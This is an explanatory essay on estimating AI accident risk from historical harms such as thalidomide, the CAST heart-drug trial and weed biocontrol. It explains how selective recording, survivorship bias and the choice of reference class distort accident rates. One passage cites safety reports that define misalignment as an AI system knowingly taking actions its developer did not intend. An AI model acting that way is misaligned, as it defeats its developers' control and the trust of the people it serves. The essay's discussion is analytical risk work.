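# Estimating AI accident risk from past harms: selection effects and the choice of reference class

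## What an accident rate drawn from history needs

An AI accident is harm from an AI system that neither its developers nor its users intended. For example, it is an accident when a hospital's triage software sends sick people home, but not when a fraudster clones a voice to empty a bank account. The most capable AI systems are new and have only a short record of such accidents, so people who want to know how often to expect them look to older technologies and policies that went wrong despite good intentions, such as thalidomide.

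The German company Chemie Grünenthal released thalidomide in the late 1950s as a sedative. Because it also relieved nausea, doctors began giving it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, reports that companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. Routine tests on rodents had found it non-toxic, according to *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy*, a clinical study of survivors. In 1961 two doctors, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, independently linked the drug to a wave of severe birth defects, many of them shortened or missing limbs. It came off the British market that November and most others by 1962. Vargesson puts the number of affected children at more than 10,000, and *Shoulder joint replacement can improve quality of life and outcome*, a paper on surgery for people with such limb defects,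 gives a range of 10,000 to 12,000. Doctors call harm caused by a treatment iatrogenic, and the term can also cover harm from any intervention meant to help.

The people behind thalidomide meant to help and did enormous harm. The inference to AI is roughly that the people building it mostly mean to help too, so it may also do enormous harm. Versions of this argument appear in a lot of writing about AI. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper against loosening AI rules, cites thalidomide as a case from another sector where a lack of regulation led to disaster. *Certified Safe* (2024) opens with an older case, a liquid form of the strep drug sulfanilamide that killed more than 100 people in the United States in 1937, and argues for an approval regime for the most advanced AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the space shuttle Challenger, whose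 explosion killed seven, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, probably has the longest list. It describes thirteen ways that AI far more capable than people could go wrong and pairs each with episodes in which a similar pattern did serious harm.

### Possible is not the same as frequent

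Most of these works are careful to write "can". *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, says that well-intentioned development "can produce catastrophic outcomes". One case is enough to prove that sort of claim, and to rebut anyone who thinks that good intentions and routine testing will keep a product safe. Thalidomide had both, or at least seemed to, and still caused severe birth defects. But readers may come away thinking that catastrophe is probable, and a single case is almost no evidence of that.

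A single known disaster, such as thalidomide, rules out only a disaster rate at or very near zero. Suppose, as an invented figure, that medicine has produced 10,000 new treatments, each with the same independent chance of ending in disaster. There would have been about 1,000 disasters if that chance was one in ten, and about ten if it was one in a thousand. Someone looking for a disaster to cite would almost certainly find one in either case, because even at the lower rate the probability that all 10,000 treatments turned out fine is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. We therefore can't tell from thalidomide alone which of these two rates is right, though they differ a hundredfold.

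Adding more cases helps less than one would expect in estimating an accident rate if the cases were chosen because they went wrong. A list of fifty disasters looks the same whether they came from 100 treatments or 10,000. A catalogue such as *Precedents for the Unprecedented* can still show how many different mechanisms lead to harm. This is close to its stated aim of showing that worries about AI follow failure patterns already familiar from elsewhere. It would be a mistake to infer an accident rate from the essay, and unfair to fault it for not providing one.

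Some purposes don't require an accident rate. A legislator who only wants to know whether a safety check could ever matter can learn that from the elixir sulfanilamide deaths of 1937 or the thalidomide disaster of 1961. But a check also delays harmless products, and how much delay is worth accepting depends on how many harmless products there are for each harmful one.

In 1936 the sociologist Robert K. Merton published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, which examined why deliberate actions so often have results that nobody foresaw. Merton gave five causes: ignorance; error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again; wanting the intended result so much that people don't consider any others; values that make an action feel obligatory whatever its consequences; and predictions that change the behavior they predict. Thalidomide fits the category of error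 rather well, since people had trusted tests on rodents, and mice are less sensitive to the drug than several other species. Merton explained why unforeseen results occur, but did not count purposive actions or work out what share of them went wrong, and was explicit that an unforeseen result need not be a bad one. The paper also describes two practical difficulties that anyone trying to count such cases will face, which are knowing whether the action caused the result and knowing what the actor intended.

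### From history to a number

Estimating an AI accident rate from history takes five steps: choosing a reference class, listing its cases, deciding what counts as harm, dividing the number of harmful cases by the total, and applying the result to AI. Forecasters call this general approach the outside view, which means predicting from the record of similar cases rather than from the details of the case at hand.

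A reference class is the set of past cases whose frequency of harm is used to estimate the chance of harm in a new one. Thalidomide belongs to many such sets. It was a sedative, a drug that doctors gave in pregnancy, a drug of the 1950s, a mass-market chemical, and a thing that people did with good intentions. We have no reason to expect the same share of disasters in each, and philosophers have long argued over whether any one class is the right one. The popular inference relies on the class of things done with good intentions, which is the least usable because nobody keeps a record of them. Even thalidomide's membership in that class is a bit uncertain. Vargesson reports that people still dispute what testing Grünenthal did and when the company learned of the danger. If the company kept selling the drug after it knew, those last months of sales belong in some other class.

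The list of cases should ideally be a complete cohort, meaning every case that started, whatever became of it. An example is all the drugs that regulators approved in some period. Disasters are easy to find, but uneventful cases are harder. A sedative that went on sale in 1958, helped some people sleep and disappeared a decade later has almost no literature, but it counts as one case, just as thalidomide does.

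An accident rate also needs a definition of one case. Thalidomide could count as one case, or as 46 national launches plus at least one refusal, because Frances Kelsey, a physician at the US Food and Drug Administration, would not approve it. *Certified Safe* puts the number of American births with thalidomide defects at 17. Counting by drug records a single catastrophe and hides the fact that thalidomide did far less damage where a reviewer blocked it, which counting by country would show.

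Where to draw the line on harm is debatable even for thalidomide, which injured 10,000 children. Patients reported nerve damage soon after the drug came out. An analyst who counts any lasting injury would have marked it as harmful before anybody knew about the birth defects, but would also mark many other drugs as harmful. An analyst who counts only interventions that did more harm than good has a different problem, because doctors now use thalidomide successfully, under close monitoring, against multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) and complications of leprosy. In Brazil, however, leprosy patients have shared their tablets with other people, and a new generation of children has the same birth defects. The 1957–62 episode counts as a harm under any reasonable definition, but whether thalidomide itself does depends on the period, the country and the use.

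The accident rate is then the number of harms divided by the number of occasions on which harm could have happened, counted as either cases in the class or people exposed. When the numerator and denominator both count cases, the result is a base rate, the share of cases in the reference class in which the event happened.

For the people who took it, thalidomide has neither number. Vargesson writes that nobody will ever know precisely how many women received the drug; companies handed out sample packets for doctors to pass on freely. The true number of affected babies is lost as well, since many probably died before birth. And the right denominator is narrower than "everyone who took thalidomide", because the drug damages an embryo only between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilization. A man who took it to sleep was never at risk of this harm, and neither was the baby of a woman who first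 took it in her sixth month. If 20,000 pregnancies met the drug inside that window, then 10,000 affected children would mean a rate of one in two. If a million did, it would mean one in a hundred. Both of those denominators are made up, and nothing in the famous figure of 10,000 helps to choose between them. (Medicine does have properly measured rates, but they come from drugs that somebody followed from approval onward.)

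### The same harms, three rates

Even with perfect records, an accident rate depends on the choice of denominator. In an invented class of 20 sleeping pills, each has 100,000 users and stays on sale for five years. Eighteen injure nobody, and the other two injure 200 people each.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per product | 2 harmful pills out of 20 | 10% |
| Per user | 400 injured people out of 2 million | 1 in 5,000 |
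| Per year on sale | 2 harmful pills in 100 pill-years | 1 in 50 |

(A pill-year is one pill on sale for one year, so 20 pills for five years make 100.)

The pills are the same in every row. A regulator deciding on the next application wants the rate per product, a person with a prescription wants the rate per user, and an insurer who covers a manufacturer one year at a time wants the rate per year. Both 10% and 0.02% are accurate, so someone can make the pills sound dangerous or safe by choosing which figure to quote.

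The choice between a rate per user and a rate per product matters more when the rate is applied to something much bigger. Suppose a new product has 100 million users and the old rates hold. The rate per user predicts 20,000 injuries. The rate per product gives a nine in ten chance of no injuries and a one in ten chance of about 200,000, because a harmful pill in the example injures one user in 500. The average is 20,000 either way. But a society might prepare quite differently for a steady number of injuries than for a small chance of a very large number at once, and the rate per user on its own doesn't show which it faces.

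### Carrying the rate over to AI

Given a sound base rate, r, for some class of past interventions, the estimate for AI is r × k, where k is how many times as often AI goes wrong as members of that class did. People who simply quote the old rate are assuming that k is 1, whether or not they realize it. We can't work out k from the history of drugs. It could be below 1, because a developer can withdraw or correct a faulty model in hours, while pills already sold stay in bathroom cabinets. It could also be above 1, because a flaw in a popular model reaches all of its users at once. People who argue from a single precedent usually skip this step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, describes how refrigerators and air conditioners that used CFCs inadvertently damaged the ozone layer, and then says that "similarly" AI poses a risk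 of environmental harm. That may well be right, but the word "similarly" is used in place of an estimate of k.

The transfer also depends on which AI harms the estimate is meant to cover, and sources classify these harms differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and warns that the categories overlap. Its malfunctions, in which systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways, come closest to accidents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which deals with AI of roughly human-level generality, makes a finer distinction. It calls a harm a mistake if the system did not know that its outputs would lead to it, and misalignment if the system took actions that it knew its developer did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise excludes misalignment from its accident category. Under the definition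 at the start of this section, mistakes and misalignment are both accidents, since neither the developers nor the users wanted the harm.

Past products such as drugs and refrigerants offer precedents for mistakes, but none, at least in any literal sense, for a product that knowingly acts against its maker's wishes. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, severe harm from mistakes is significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. If that's correct, even a perfectly accurate accident rate from the history of medicine would mainly cover the smaller part of the severe accidents that people worry about.

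Counts of AI's own incidents need the same care over boundaries. Under the coding rules in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, a harm is classed as intended use if the system was doing what it is evidently for, including harm from its errors, bias or design. Harm from a use outside that purpose is classed as misuse. So if someone is hurt by relying on a general chatbot for something it was never for, the harm would seem to count as misuse even though nobody meant any harm. An analyst who counted only intended-use incidents as accidents would leave that case out.

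### Two ways for selection to mislead

All of the above assumes that the list of cases is complete, and historical lists rarely are. In the example of the 20 pills, the true rate per product is 10%. If people remember both harmful pills, because there were lawsuits and documentaries, but only three of the eighteen harmless ones, the record has two harmful pills out of five, and the rate looks like 40%. If instead all 20 pills are on the list, but nobody ever connected one of the harmful pills with the injuries it caused, the record has one harmful pill out of 20, and the rate looks like 5%. The rate would also look too low if a maker quietly dropped a pill after injuries in an early trial and that pill never reached any list.

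So selection can make harm look more common than it was if the record is missing harmless cases, or less common if it is missing harmful ones. A record can be missing both, and readers can't tell from the final percentage which loss was larger.

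## Why remembered disasters make harm look common

Selective memory made the harm rate of the 20 sleeping pills look like 40% instead of 10%. The size of that error depends on the recording ratio, how many times more likely a harmful case is to enter the record than a harmless one. The ratio for the pills was 6 because people remembered all of the harmful ones and a sixth of the harmless ones. The record can be an archive, a news database, a list in an essay or one person's memory.

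### The selection formula

Suppose that a share p of all the cases in some class did harm. A harmful case has probability s1 of entering the record, and a harmless case has probability s0. Out of N cases, pN did harm, and about p·s1·N of those reach the record. The other (1 − p)·N did no harm, and about (1 − p)·s0·N of those reach it. N cancels when we divide the recorded harmful cases by all the recorded cases, which leaves:

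harmful share of the record = p·s1 / (p·s1 + (1 − p)·s0)

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 treatments, or 2%, did serious harm. Journalists, lawyers and historians wrote up half of the harmful ones (s1 = 0.5) and one in 200 of the others (s0 = 0.005). The record then contains 100 harmful treatments and 49 others, so about 67% of the recorded treatments are harmful. Someone could read every entry without error and still conclude that two in three treatments do serious harm, when only one in fifty does.

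The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of harmful cases for each harmless one:

observed odds = true odds × (s1 / s0)

The true odds are 200 to 9,800, or about 0.0204. Multiplying them by the recording ratio, s1/s0 = 100, gives observed odds of about 2.04, which correspond to the same 67%.

Only the ratio matters, not how thorough the record is. If the writers doubled their efforts and covered every harmful treatment and one in 100 of the others, the record would have twice as many entries and would still be 67% harmful. A catalogue of disasters such as *Precedents for the Unprecedented* has an s0 of zero, so no correction can recover p from it. (If many harms go undetected, the ratio can also fall below 1.)

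Running the formula backwards means dividing the observed odds by the recording ratio. For a record that is 67% harmful, the answer depends heavily on the ratio one assumes:

| Assumed recording ratio | Implied true rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% |

Two people who agree on every entry in the record can therefore disagree more than eightfold about the danger, if one thinks the ratio is 10 and the other thinks it is 100. They can't work out the ratio from the record alone. To measure it, they would need a complete cohort, and would check how many of its harmful and harmless cases appear in the record. But with that cohort, they could count the harmful cases directly and would hardly need the record.

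The correction is more useful for checking how much selection a claim requires. If half the cases in a record are harmful and a skeptic believes the true rate is 1%, then harmful cases must be 99 times as likely to be recorded as harmless ones for the skeptic to be right. We can then ask whether recording ratios that large occur in practice.

### Memory and the news

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, since common things are easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. In a typical English text, about twice as many words have K as their third letter as have it as their first. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people about K and four other consonants that are also more frequent in third place, and 105 of them judged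 first place to be more common for most of the letters. It is easier to search memory for words that begin with K than for words with K in the middle. Past interventions are probably similar, in that most people can recall a few that went badly but would find it hard to search their memory for ones after which nothing much happened.

Another of their experiments comes close to measuring a recording ratio. Participants heard a list of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Those who then tried to write down the names recalled an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others, or 65% against 42%. The ratio of these rates is only about 1.5, but it was enough to make the smaller group a majority of the names recalled. Another 99 people heard the lists and judged whether there were more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex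 with the famous names.

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, moved from laboratory lists of names to real harms. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters which of two causes of death was more common, using pairs drawn from a list of 41. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only about a fifth of each group picked stroke. On average, the students thought accidental deaths were 25 times as frequent as deaths from stroke. In a later experiment in the paper, people estimated the yearly deaths from each cause after learning the true figure for one of them. The group given the figure for motor vehicle accidents estimated 688 tornado deaths, compared with about 90 in the statistics, and 2,138 diabetes deaths, compared with about 39,000.

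Part of this error was that people tended to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, regardless of how dramatic they were, perhaps because people start from a middling number and don't adjust far enough. But compared with other causes about as frequent, the ones people overestimated most were sensational, such as floods, homicide and tornadoes.

Lichtenstein and colleagues counted the deaths reported in 184 days of 1975 issues of the daily newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, to see where such impressions might come from. The newspaper reported 278 deaths from homicide and 111 from all diseases combined. Disease killed about 92 times as many Americans as homicide did, so a homicide was roughly 230 times as likely as a death from disease to be reported. The newspaper also reported 36 tornado deaths, which may have been every tornado death in the country on those dates. It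 reported no deaths from diabetes, which killed 39,000 people a year. In a 1979 companion article, two members of the team, Combs and Slovic, reported a similar bias in another newspaper.

A death from disease is not a harmless case, so 230 is not exactly the ratio in the formula. But the arithmetic is the same for any two kinds of event, so the figure still suggests that ratios in the hundreds are realistic. The gap between a disaster and a non-event could easily be wider. Lichtenstein and colleagues quote the author Richard Bach on a young couple who were afraid on their first ride in a small plane. Bach explained that they had read about crashes but had never seen a report of a little plane that took off, flew around and landed safely.

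News outlets still seem to select deaths much as they did in 1975. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. Together, these figures imply that homicide received about 340 times as much coverage per death as heart disease and cancer. The three outlets differed little, and Acisu (2025), in a methods note of the same title, reports similar results for more than 200 American news sources.

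Terrorism's share of coverage was over 18,000 times its share of deaths, but this is the least reliable figure in the comparison as well as the most striking. Acisu counted articles that mention a topic more than once, including articles about terrorism in conflicts, while the death count covers only the 16 people whom terrorists killed in the United States that year. Much of the coverage presumably concerned attacks abroad. The other ratios are also affected by broad article counts, though less so. For example, an article about insulin prices counts as coverage of diabetes. Even so, a factor of 43 is large enough to allow for such errors, and lists of AI incidents that draw on press reports probably have a large recording ratio as well.

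The evidence that people absorb this distortion is weaker than textbooks suggest. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalyzed the 1978 data along with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that used the same causes of death and also measured media coverage. The media overrepresented dramatic deaths in all three. But only the original American participants reliably overestimated dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones, and the pooled data favored no such difference by about seven to one. The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among their own acquaintances predicted their judgments far better than media coverage did. Pachur compared only the ranking of the causes, which can miss finer distortions, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that people simply adopt the media's distortions.

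It is less reassuring for reference classes such as new drugs or new technologies. Nearly everyone knows someone who died of heart disease and can check the headlines against that experience, but very few people know anyone who launched a safe sedative. A list of precedents compiled from books and news archives will also have the same recording ratio as those sources, however good the analyst's intuitions about risk may be.

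Knowing about the problem doesn't seem to be enough to fix it. Lichtenstein and colleagues told some participants that publicity and memorability were likely to bias their answers, and asked them to allow for it. In one version, they showed people 19 badly wrong answers from earlier participants and asked for better ones. People who got the explanation moved closer to the truth 54% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. This fits the formula, because someone who knows that the ratio is above 1 knows which way to adjust, but not whether to divide the odds by 2 or by 200.

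### Choosing cases by how they ended

Researchers can introduce the same selection on purpose by studying only cases that had the outcome they want to explain. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested the arguments of three respected studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed in all three.

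Studies that look only at disasters distort explanations as well as rates. Suppose ten products out of 1,000 ended in disaster, and an investigator finds that testing was rushed for eight of the ten. If companies rushed testing for 800 of the 1,000 products, the disaster rate was 1% for both the rushed products (8 of 800) and the careful ones (2 of 200), and rushing made no difference. If companies rushed only 100 products, the rates were 8% and about 0.2%, and rushing looks very dangerous. The ten disaster files are identical in both cases, so the investigator has to look at products that turned out fine to know which case is real.

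This applies to the lessons people draw from lists of precedents for AI accidents. Overconfident developers and inadequate tests appear often in histories of disasters. They may have been just as common in the development of products that worked, but far fewer people have written histories of those products.

*Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on the debate over selection in qualitative research, argues that researchers need to worry about the problem even if they care only about the cases in front of them. An investigator who says that rushing caused a particular disaster relies on a belief about what happens to rushed products in general.

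### Cane toads and the full record of weed control

Biological control means releasing a pest's natural enemies to reduce its numbers. It is a good test of whether remembered disasters make harm look common, because the releases are deliberate and usually need official approval, and specialists have kept lists of them, so uneventful releases are on record too.

The most famous failure of biological control is the cane toad. In 1935 Australian scientists released the toad in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. It did little to control the beetles, spread across the north of the country, and has poisoned large numbers of the native animals that try to eat it. Many people who know of only one case of biological control know this one, so 100% of the cases they know of were harmful.

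Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, started from the list of releases instead. An existing catalogue had 365 species that 75 countries released against weeds in the twentieth century. They added 147 agents from the literature and from experts, which brought the total to 512 up to May 2012, nearly all insects. They then searched for reports of damage to plants other than the target and graded it on a five-step scale from minimal to massive. Damage counts as significant if it is moderate, the middle step, or worse, which roughly means that it harms a plant's population and not just individual plants that recover.

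| Worst recorded effect on other plants | Agents | Share of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 91.6% |
| Minimal | 33 | 6.4% |
| Minor | 6 | 1.2% |
| Moderate, major or massive | 4 | 0.8% |

The total may count some species twice because the 147 additions come from separate national lists, but even with the original 365 as the denominator, the share would be only 1.1%. The definition of harm affects the result more. Counting any feeding on the wrong plant as harm gives a rate of 8.4%, ten times the rate under the narrower definition.

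The four serious cases involved three beetles and a moth. One of the beetles is a weevil that people released in North America to control weedy thistles, but it also attacks native thistles. The cactus moth became famous for clearing invasive prickly pear in Australia. People also introduced it in the Caribbean, and it later reached Florida and now threatens one of the rarest plants in North America. The moth is one of the best-known successes of biological control and one of its worst failures, and which of these a record includes depends on who compiled it.

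Suckling and Sforza point out that only two of the four species did their damage where people had deliberately introduced them. Counting only those two would halve the rate. It seems better to include all four in an accident rate, because spread beyond the intended area is one of the main ways this sort of intervention goes wrong.

Four agents did serious harm and 508 did not, so the true odds of serious harm are about 0.008. Someone who can name four weed-control releases, two of which did serious harm, would put the odds at 1, which implies a recording ratio of about 127. That seems plausible, since Suckling and Sforza describe the serious cases as atypical but very frequently cited. Even the specialist literature would mislead a reader who started from reports of damage instead of the list of releases, because they would find 43 agents, four of which did serious harm, and get a rate of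 9%.

The cane toad is not among the 512, because it was released to control an insect, not a weed. Weed agents are mostly insects that eat a narrow range of plants, and researchers usually test this before a release, whereas a cane toad will eat almost any small animal. We therefore can't use the weed record to estimate how often releases like the toad's go wrong, and the rate could be much higher. The toad is also a poor guide to weed control, even though both are forms of biological control.

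A harder objection is that 0.8% is the share of agents with *known* serious effects, and Suckling and Sforza concede that most programs lacked follow-up studies after the release. They reply that someone would probably have noticed a plant population in decline, even if minor feeding escaped attention. That is plausible for a conspicuous cactus in Florida but less so for an obscure herb in a region with few botanists. They found 43 agents that attacked the wrong plants, while an earlier count they cite, covering the years up to 2000, found only 12. Some of the increase must come from new releases and a wider search, and nearly all the added cases were mild, but it does show that the number of known effects grows as people look for them.

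If observers caught only one serious harm in four, the true number of agents that caused serious harm would be 16, or about 3%. If they caught one in ten, it would be 40, or about 8%. That would be bad news for the people who approve releases and a reason to pay for better monitoring, but it is still well below what people would guess from the cane toad.

The denominator should also exclude agents that died out soon after release, because they had little opportunity to do harm. In New Zealand, about 36% of weed agents failed to establish themselves. If the same share failed everywhere, about 328 agents had a real chance to do lasting damage, and the four known cases are 1.2% of those.

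## Why undetected and abandoned harms make it look rare

Some of the 508 weed agents with no known serious effects may have done damage that nobody looked for. Other harmful interventions never appear on any list. Both problems lead to survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that got through some filter.

### Wald and the missing planes

In the story, American officers find that most of the bullet holes in returning bombers are in the wings and fuselage, so they decide to put armor there. The statistician Abraham Wald tells them to armor the engines instead, because the planes hit there never came back. A drawing of a plane covered in red dots often accompanies the story. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced the drawing to Cameron Moll, who made it around 2005 and showed it in talks about web design.

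Little of this has a reliable source. According to the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the evidence about Wald's work on aircraft damage consists of his memoranda and two vague passages in a colleague's memoir. Anything else is fiction or, at best, plausible reconstruction. That probably includes the claim in Outlook India, a news magazine, that Britain's Royal Air Force added armor on Wald's advice and then lost fewer planes.

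The memoranda deal with a harder problem than where to put armor. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, worked out how to estimate the chance that a hit brings down a plane, given only the damage on the planes that returned and the number that didn't. (The date is that of a reprint. Wald wrote the memoranda during the war, and CNA, the research organization that reprinted them, notes that analysts later used the method on data from Korea and Vietnam.)

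In one worked example, 400 planes fly a mission. Of these, 320 return without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, four with three, two with four and two with five. The other 20 are lost. The returning planes took 102 hits in total, none of which brought a plane down, so someone who studied only these planes would conclude that hits are harmless.

Wald assumed that enemy fire caused every loss, that no plane was due to take more than five hits, and that each hit had the same chance, q, of leaving the plane in the air. A plane then survives two hits with probability q², so the 20 that returned with two hits imply 20/q² that were due to take two. The groups must add up to the 80 planes that did not come through untouched:

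32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so about one hit in seven brought down a plane. Later memoranda extend the method to separate parts of the plane, including the engines. This extension is the closest the memoranda come to the popular story.

The correction works because the air force knew how many planes had taken off, so it had a complete cohort. For most kinds of intervention, nobody has counted all the attempts, and the harmful ones can go missing from the record in several ways.

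### Treatments that developers dropped

Developers abandon many drugs during testing, so a list of approved drugs leaves out those whose harm showed up early. The list is fine for estimating the risk of an approved drug, but it understates how often attempts to help people do harm.

Abandoning a treatment early can also hide evidence that similar treatments may be dangerous. In 1980 British doctors gave just under 100 heart attack patients either lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, or a placebo. Nine people on lorcainide died, compared with one on placebo. The doctors attributed the difference to chance, the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results stayed unpublished until 1993. By then a much larger trial had found the same kind of harm in similar drugs already on the market.

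### Heart drugs that seemed to work

The larger trial was the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors in the 1980s knew that these people were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so it was natural to expect them to prevent deaths too. *Preliminary report* (1989), the first paper on the trial's results, points out that nobody knew whether they did.

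According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), the trial enrolled 2,309 people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. Their average age was 61, and all had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms from them. Everyone first tried one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. The investigators then randomly assigned the 1,727 people whose extra beats a drug had suppressed to receive either that drug or a placebo. This should have favored the drugs, because it excluded the people for whom they had visibly failed.

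The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms in 1989 because too many people on the drugs were dying. The final figures for those arms, from the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* and NEJM Journal Watch (1991), cover an average of ten months:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the encainide arms | 432 | 425 |
| Patients in the flecainide arms | 323 | 318 |
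| Total patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeats | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate and caused about one extra death for every 21 people who took them. Most of the extra deaths were of the kind that doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent. The investigators continued with moricizine in a second trial, CAST-II, but stopped that early too. *First CAST ... Then CAST-II* reports that too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on moricizine.

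Doctors who prescribed these drugs had almost no chance of noticing the harm. Sudden death was common, with more than 400,000 cases a year in the United States according to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry. A doctor with 40 patients like those in CAST would expect 1.4 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 3.3 with them. But three or more deaths would occur about one time in six even if none of the patients took the drugs. Each death would also have an obvious explanation in the patient's earlier heart attack, and heart monitors showed that the treatment was working.

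Thalidomide's harm was far easier to see than that of encainide and flecainide, because missing limbs are so rare in newborns that a few cases in one clinic stand out. A harm's visibility depends much more on how common the same event is without the intervention than on how many people it kills. Researchers needed a placebo group to detect the harm from those two drugs, and few social programs have ever had a comparison group.

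### Slow harms

Time hid the effects of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 doctors in Boston linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. The daughters were in their teens or early twenties, and seven of the first eight patients had mothers who had taken DES. Doctors made the connection partly because this cancer was almost unknown at that age. If the drug had instead caused a few more ordinary cancers at 70, it might still count as safe. (Leaded gasoline also spread for decades before most countries acted on its harm.)

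Slow harm looks rarer still when use is growing. Suppose a product injures people 20 years after they first use it, and the total number of people who have ever used it doubles every five years. Only one in 16 of today's total started at least 20 years ago, so dividing the known injuries by that total gives a rate about 16 times too low. Counting only people who started at least 20 years ago removes the error, but a five-year-old product has no such users yet.

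### Harms that nobody has to report

Even when doctors suspect that a drug has harmed a patient, they may not report it. Many countries have relied on doctors to report adverse drug reactions voluntarily. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared these reports with a more intensive search, for example of hospital records. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in some comparisons, but most of them still went unreported.

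*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review of why health workers underreport these reactions. The earlier review had found that their knowledge and attitudes, such as the belief that only severe reactions are worth reporting, mattered a great deal. The update lists the lack of any obligation to report among the newer reasons.

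If 94% of reactions go unreported, the true number is about 17 times the reported number. But the multiplier is less than six if 82% go unreported and 50 if 98% do, so an estimate corrected this way is very uncertain.

Under-reporting has a much smaller effect on a rate per product. Suppose a drug injures 100 people and each injury has an independent 6% chance of being reported. The chance of no reports is 0.94^100, or about 0.2%, so the drug will almost certainly produce at least one. A drug that injures ten people will produce none more than half the time. Counting reports therefore greatly underestimates the number of injured people, but the harmful drugs it misses are mainly those that injured few. This doesn't hold for drugs like encainide, because doctors report only the reactions they suspect a drug caused.

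### What a clean record rules out

With no harm on record at all, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate could still be well above it. If each case has an independent probability p of harm, the chance that n cases all turn out fine is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

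The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call this method the rule of three. After 300 cases without harm, the upper bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a record with no harm would occur less than 5% of the time.

A bound of 1% can still allow a lot of harm. A product that injured none of its first 300 users might injure a million people out of 100 million. The cases must also match the rate being estimated. If 3,000 patients did well on one drug, they count as 3,000 cases for a rate per user but only one for a rate per product. Someone who looks for a clean record can also usually find one. If 20 products each injure 1% of their users, and 300 people try each product, about one product will have a clean record by luck.

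The rule also assumes that someone would have recognized the harm. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1990) reports that drug companies had data on more than 3,000 patients who took encainide or flecainide before CAST, and that the data showed no sign of the danger. Taken at face value, those data put the rate of deaths from the drugs below 0.1%. In CAST it was about 4.8%, nearly 50 times as high. The earlier patients may have been healthier, but some of them surely died, and without a placebo group nobody could tell which deaths the drugs had caused.

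If observers recognize only a share d of harms, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). If d is 6%, 3,000 cases with no recognized harm give a bound of 1.7%, the same as 180 fully monitored cases with no harm.

### Disasters that leave no observers

A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes history an unreliable guide to the largest risks. They write mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, since the deep past contains little evidence about man-made ones.

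In their simplest model, a catastrophe has probability P of happening in some period, and humanity has probability Q of surviving it. People who are alive afterwards either had no catastrophe, with probability 1 − P, or had one and survived it, with probability PQ. So the chance that survivors find a catastrophe in their past is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

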